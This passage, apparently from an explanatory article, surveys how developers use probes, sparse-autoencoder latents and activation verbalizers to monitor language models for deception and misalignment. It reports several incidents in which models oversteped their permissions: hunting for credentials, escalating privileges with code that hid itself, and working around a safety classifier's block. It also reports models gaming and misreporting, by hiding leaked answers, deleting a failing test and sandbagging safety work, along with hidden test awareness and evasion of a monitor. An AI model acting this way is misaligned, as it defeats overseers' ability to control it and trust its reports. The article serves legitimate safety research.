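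Their monitor was given only conversations in which the model had chosen the hinted answer, and had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The model produced no written reasoning that could reveal this. The monitor was the model itself plus a small set of extra weights, which the researchers switched on after the conversation to answer a yes-or-no question about it. It could use everything the model had computed up to that point. As a check, the researchers either added a random vector to the activations or subtracted it, and the monitor learned to distinguish the two.

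They then trained monitors on altered copies of the conversations. The labels still described what the model had done in the original conversations, but the activations were no longer the ones that had produced the answer. The table gives the average AUROC for each version.

| Conversation the monitor sees | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
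| Same words, in one tagged message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original after a note that it is a replay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original computations always gave the best result, but they beat the best altered version by at most 0.014. The ranking was the same in a second task, where an agent reviewed code containing a hidden instruction to approve it. The advantage was often larger for conversations where paraphrasing the question changed whether the hint mattered. In those cases the model's behaviour depended on the exact wording, so a monitor gains more from seeing what the model did with that wording.

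For misuse, the result suggests that an operator doesn't need to use the monitored model's own activations. Another capable model can also read the conversation and judge whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Rakuten's detector already works this way, running messages through a separate, smaller model. The main reason to use the monitored model's activations is that the model already computes them when it runs.

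For misalignment, the original model matters more than these small differences suggest. All the altered conversations went through the same model, so a hidden goal stored in its weights could also influence the activations in a replay. That goal would be absent from a different model. In one of the tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, two models gave the same denial but only one was lying, so no monitor could tell them apart from the words alone. The experiment by Oldfield and colleagues measures only what is lost when the same model processes a conversation differently. The model was choosing between two one-word answers and had no reason to conceal its choice. The loss might be greater in a long task where the model was planning something.

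### Does planted deception resemble the real thing?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that any available test contains the deception that matters most: strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They compare simpler cases to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be planning to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. One could find out by watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. The sleeper agents may likewise have learned a habit that the year sets off, rather than a plan to deceive.

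Instructing a model to lie has a different problem, because the model may write fiction rather than try to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from a widely used honesty test, in which a secret service agent is hiding a security breach from the president. The model wrote a scene that described the agent's posture and steady voice. The reply contradicted the facts the model had been given, so the test would count it as dishonest. But Gemini seemed to be doing much the same as a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue without trying to deceive the reader.

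A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept saying so under questioning and seemed to believe it. A detector that classified its answer as honest might be correct, even though the answer was false.

Training a belief into a model doesn't avoid these problems, because researchers still have to check that the model holds it by finding some sign of the belief in the model's reasoning or its behaviour elsewhere. Cooney and colleagues recognise that this is circular, since showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore include only lies that some method can already expose. Researchers can't include the most worrying model, one that no current method can expose, because they have no way to label it.

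Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple lies might also detect strategic deception. But they argue that nobody can currently show this, and that a company would need good evidence before it delayed a release because of an alarm. They see some promise in studying agents, whose actions can contradict what they say. An agent that deletes a log file and then denies having touched it gives researchers more evidence than a chatbot that contradicts itself.

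Hollinsworth and colleagues came closest in these experiments to testing deception that researchers had not planted. Chinese models often give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and no safety researcher trained them to do so. Probes distinguished these answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest, which is good evidence that probes can work on unplanted falsehoods. But the test used only the most clearly false and most clearly truthful answers, and the models may be repeating a position they learned in training rather than trying to deceive anyone.

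## Searches for misalignment in frontier models

A company inspecting its newest model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, unlike researchers who plant a hidden goal in a model and know what a successful search should find. The company therefore has to decide which signs would be worrying and look for those.

In 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* identified some early candidates to look for, including latents for deception, power-seeking, secrecy and sycophancy. But as Templeton and colleagues warned, a model can represent lying without lying. The list also couldn't show which latents would be active while a model was working on a task. By February 2026, Anthropic was trying out SAE latents as a practical tool for investigating Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour. Two months later, it reported using them to search for misbehaviour during the training of Claude Mythos Preview.

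### Monitoring a model during training

Late in training, a model like Mythos Preview attempts many tasks, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. This can teach the model to cheat if cheating scores well. Each attempt produces a transcript, and people can read only a small fraction of them.

Anthropic's researchers chose most of their targets in advance, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress. They used automatically generated pairs of contrasting examples to find the SAE latents that matched each concept. The SAE was trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They then added latents that had stood out when they investigated individual transcripts.

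At intervals during training, the researchers sampled transcripts and recorded each latent's peak activation. They flagged a transcript if this peak was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers dropped groups where the latent was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a liar in it. People then reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups.

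This procedure takes account of the warning in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, because someone checks what the model was doing when the latent activated. But the threshold is relative, so each latent would flag about 1% of transcripts even from a well-behaved model, and nobody can calculate how many bad episodes the search missed. The search is best understood as a way of choosing which transcripts to read.

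Anthropic describes three of the many episodes it found. In one, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would determine its score. In another, the model had a task in a web browser, decided that its tools weren't enough, and ran commands from the computer's application finder. Latents for stealth and for bypassing security were active. In the third, a mistake in the task left the model with no tool for deleting the files it had to delete, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it planned this.

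A person reading these transcripts could have seen what the model did. The latents helped mainly by picking out the transcripts, which a language model reading all of them might also have done at greater expense. The guilt latent also suggested that the model represented emptying the files as wrong, even though it was a valid solution. Anthropic worried that rewarding that solution could teach the model to ignore other restrictions.

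The company fixed some of the training problems that the search revealed, but it never used the latents' activity as a training signal. Doing so might have taught the model to misbehave without activating those latents, which would have made the search useless.

### Destructive actions

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes went much too far to finish a task. In one session, a user wanted a signed change to some code, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It looked for them in the file system and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. Latents for data leaks and risky code were active as it did so.

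The researchers also used an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of the model trained to describe a single activation in words. Its descriptions can contain false details, so the researchers trust them mostly when the same concept appears at many tokens. Here the verbalizer described a risky attempt to extract secrets, with little chance of working. Together, the two tools suggested that the model represented its actions as unsafe, but neither gave clear evidence that it represented them as wrong.

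The tools gave seemingly conflicting readings of another episode. A safety classifier had stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the block, then left a place in the script where the user could add the setting later. Latents for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither, but the verbalizer's descriptions indicated that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the act of getting around a check, whether or not the model regarded this as wrong. A latent's label can therefore make an episode sound more sinister than it was. The classifier also blocked the second attempt, so catching this one didn't require reading the activations.

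To find out what makes destructive actions more likely, the researchers took real internal sessions in which the model had done something hard to reverse without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. They cut each session off just before the act and had the model continue it many times while they steered it with different directions. They derived directions for emotions from stories about characters who felt them, and directions for personality traits from models prompted to act them out.

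Steering with directions for calm feelings, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made the model think less before it acted and made destructive acts more common. Directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did those for being cautious, analytical or a perfectionist. Without steering, positive emotion directions were also more active just before destructive acts than before harmless pauses for thought in similar sessions.

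Reading the text would have revealed the destructive acts but not the influence of positive emotions on them. The researchers had chosen a broad set of directions that might matter, and this effect surprised them. A monitor that checked only for signs of malice would have missed it. If the explanation is right, the model did this damage because it didn't stop to think, rather than because it had a hidden goal.

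Anthropic had less success explaining how training had produced the bad behaviour. After post-training (the stage that turns a model into an assistant), the model cheated and overstepped its instructions more often than before, but concealed things and took destructive actions slightly less often. The researchers couldn't trace these changes to particular latents, partly because a latent's effect on behaviour often changed during training. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes worked better, because it turned up examples that had reinforced the behaviour. Marks had drawn a similar lesson from the auditing game.

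### When a warning latent leads to a refusal

In the session where the model hunted for credentials, when the researchers turned down the "risky code" latent, the model stopped considering the hunt and went about the task in ordinary ways. When they turned it up strongly, the hunt also stopped, but the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other sessions, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common and a larger one led to refusals.

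Anthropic's explanation is that such latents represent both the forbidden act and disapproval of it. A weak signal may make the act more salient to the model, while a strong one triggers the refusal. In support of this, the ten emotion directions most similar to the "risky code" latent are all negative, such as disgust and rage. But the similarity is slight, with a cosine of at most 0.13, where 1 would mean identical directions.

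The latent is awkward to use as an alarm because it can be active both when the model is about to break a rule and when it is about to refuse. A reader can easily tell the two apart from what the model does next. To learn whether the latent influences the choice, the researchers would have to change the activations, because the text doesn't show this.

### Concealment

In two internal sessions, early versions of the model broke a rule and then covered it up. Anthropic has not seen this in the final version.

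In the first, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it inserted code into a configuration file to run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have. It designed the code to disable itself afterwards, and the code included a comment with an innocent explanation, that this would keep later file comparisons tidy. A latent for concealed or deceptive actions was active while the model wrote the line that activated the exploit. Latents for strategic manipulation were active as it ran the clean-up commands, which the verbalizer described as a way to avoid detection. The text alone justified a closer look because the model had already called its plan "sneaky", but the activations helped with the harder question of whether to believe the comment.

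In the second session, the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While dealing with another problem, it ran an overly broad search and saw the answer. It submitted the number without explaining where it came from, and widened the margin of error so the result wouldn't look suspicious. It said so in its written reasoning, where any reader could have caught it.

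Latents for cheating and for avoiding suspicion became active only after the answer had appeared. No worrying latent was active when the model wrote the search, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the leak was an accident. That is plausible, but the absence of an active latent is weak evidence because dictionaries leave out so many concepts.

Anthropic has since measured a related behaviour from the text alone. It gave models coding tasks in which the solution had leaked into the files, and checked whether they admitted using it. In September, it reported that 70.1% of the time, Mythos 5.1 had used a leaked answer without telling the user. Once researchers can describe a bad behaviour this precisely, an ordinary test may be enough to track it.

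### Tests and graders that the model doesn't mention

A model could pass every test by behaving well only when it recognises that it is being tested. To look for this awareness, Anthropic used its automated audits, in which another AI model tests the target model in invented situations. The researchers applied the verbalizer to the last token before each of the target's replies, where the target often stores information about the coming reply.

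They found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the replies, and usually the model hadn't mentioned it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In one audit, the model refused to buy weapons-grade uranium on a fictional black market and discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer described the conversation as a safety evaluation. In real internal coding sessions, they found such signs in only 7 of about 2,700 replies.

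Text can't show awareness that a model leaves unstated, so researchers had to look inside the model. It is hard to know whether to trust the tool. A simple probe, built by contrasting prompts that mention a test with prompts that don't, was noisy, and its results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's.

The researchers also suppressed three directions related to being tested or watched, to see whether the model would behave worse. In an early version, misbehaviour increased modestly, mostly because the model became more willing to help people with misuse. Deception and power-seeking changed little. This is somewhat reassuring, but only to the extent that the three directions captured the awareness that affects the model's behaviour.

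The verbalizer uncovered a related problem, reasoning about graders, in two training transcripts. In one, the model was told not to use macros but used them anyway, then added an unused variable to claim that it hadn't. The verbalizer described this as a trick to fool a checker. In the other, the model broke a previously passing test, deleted the test file and didn't mention this in its report. The verbalizer referred to grading at about 10% of the tokens, although the model never wrote about grading.

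The false declaration and the deletion were visible in the transcripts, but the reasoning about a grader was hidden. Anthropic did not test whether this reasoning had caused the behaviour. The researchers found no SAE latent for the reasoning and suspect that their dictionary was too small. Whatever the reason, an SAE can miss problems that nobody has thought of.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

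Anthropic changed both its tools and the transcripts it searched with each of the next three releases.

| Model | Main tool | Transcripts | Examples of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | SAE latents | Samples from training | Reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, test awareness, distress |
| Fable 5, June | Trained probes, then a verbalizer | Every transcript for most of post-training | Reward hacking, dishonesty, test awareness, emotions |
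| Fable 5.1, September | Verbalizer | Those that behavioural monitoring had flagged | Gaps between the model's internal state and its words |
| Fable 5.2, November | AI investigator with interpretability tools | Automated audits | Test awareness that affects a choice |

The probes for Fable 5 were the closest Anthropic came to a routine monitor for misalignment. Anthropic ran them on every reinforcement-learning transcript, not just a sample, during most of post-training, but didn't use them as a live alarm like the misuse probes that block customers' requests. It kept reward hacking, dishonesty and test awareness as targets, and broadened distress to emotions in general. Both lists of targets give only examples, so Anthropic may still have looked for "unsafe behaviour", which only the earlier list mentions.

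The probes only selected transcripts. An AI investigator then applied a verbalizer to the most concerning ones, looking for places where the model's activations didn't fit its stated reasoning. In one transcript, which an "instruction violation" probe had flagged, the model was told to search a collection of papers exhaustively but stopped after one query. The verbalizer's output suggested that the model thought it was running out of tokens, although it had 2.43 million left. The text showed that the model had stopped early but gave no hint of this reason.

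Some probes caught problems they were not chosen to detect. A probe for boredom flagged a model that had copied the reference solution to a coding task, presented the result as its own work and left the source out of its report. A broad set of targets can therefore catch problems that a carefully chosen set would miss, as long as somebody reads the flagged transcripts.

Researchers had noticed awareness of graders in Mythos Preview, and with Fable 5 they looked for it specifically. They ran the verbalizer on 50 random tokens from each of a set of coding transcripts and had Claude judge whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. This awareness increased during training and was more common in tasks where the grader was another AI model and seemed easier to exploit. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning showed the same increase but flagged far fewer episodes. Simple contrast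 directions supported the verbalizer's results. SAEs failed again, possibly because "a grader will judge this" combines several concepts and no single latent represents it.

This time the researchers tested for an effect by suppressing grader awareness. The model then earned less reward in these tasks and did less of what graders apparently liked, such as announcing that it had followed the instructions, but its solutions changed little. Anthropic saw no serious harm in this but thinks the awareness needs monitoring because it could affect how a model's behaviour carries over from training to real use.

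Test awareness was harder to measure. The researchers compared the verbalizer, a set of probes, and the model's own answer when asked how likely it was that a conversation was a test. All three distinguished audits from real sessions, but their scores were only weakly correlated. For audits built from real coding sessions, the probes gave scores similar to those for genuine use, while the other two measures gave clearly higher scores. Someone relying on the probes alone would have concluded that these audits were realistic.

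Suppressing test awareness in Fable 5 also gave a less clear result than before. One of the three directions made misbehaviour noticeably more common, but some control directions, built from irrelevant pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, had effects of similar size. Part of the increase may therefore have come simply from disturbing the model's activations.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic started from transcripts in which the model had already behaved suspiciously. It found ten patterns, including cases where the model represented the user as having approved an action when they hadn't, or seemed to have settled on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it. Anthropic doesn't consider any of the patterns a sign of serious misalignment. This is a sensible way to find out why a model behaved badly, but it can't find a model that conceals its aims and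 behaves well, and finding such models was the original appeal of examining activations.

By the release of Fable 5.2, Anthropic was scoring test awareness in a way that allowed comparison across models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge rates it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the awareness to a particular choice the model made. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Fable 5.2's transcripts reached that level, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures count whole transcripts, so they aren't comparable with the 7.6% of replies for Mythos Preview. cheema also objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell how far to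 discount the audits' good results.

### Doubts about whether the searches are enough

Between June and September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, not to its searches of activations.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the case for the new estimate. It claims, among other things, that severe, pervasive misalignment the company hasn't discovered is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this claim on the assessment of each model's alignment, experience with earlier models, and two arguments about training. One limitation it lists is that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

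In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

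If limited capability is the main protection, the case for safety will have to depend more on the searches as models improve. Reading what a model writes may also become a less reliable way to monitor it. Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that read everything it wrote, including its reasoning. It succeeded only about 4% to 5% of the time, but more often than any earlier model. When given plenty of time to think, older models tended to mention the side task in their reasoning, while Mythos Preview kept its reasoning on the main task.

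OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes underperformance that no researcher had planted and that the company's monitors mostly missed. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. To measure the problem, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the stated purpose was safety research, and about 16% when it was research into making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap.

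The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, but the model instead did worse work without saying so.

This is hard to detect with any monitor that judges one transcript at a time, whether it reads text or activations. A model that gives up and blames an obstacle may be telling the truth, and at these success rates most items go unfinished anyway. Comparing the two sets of tasks reveals the gap and requires no access to activations. A probe for ethical doubt might pick out transcripts worth reading, but a developer would first have to think of doubt as a possible reason for poor work. OpenAI found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, but could not identify the exact cause.
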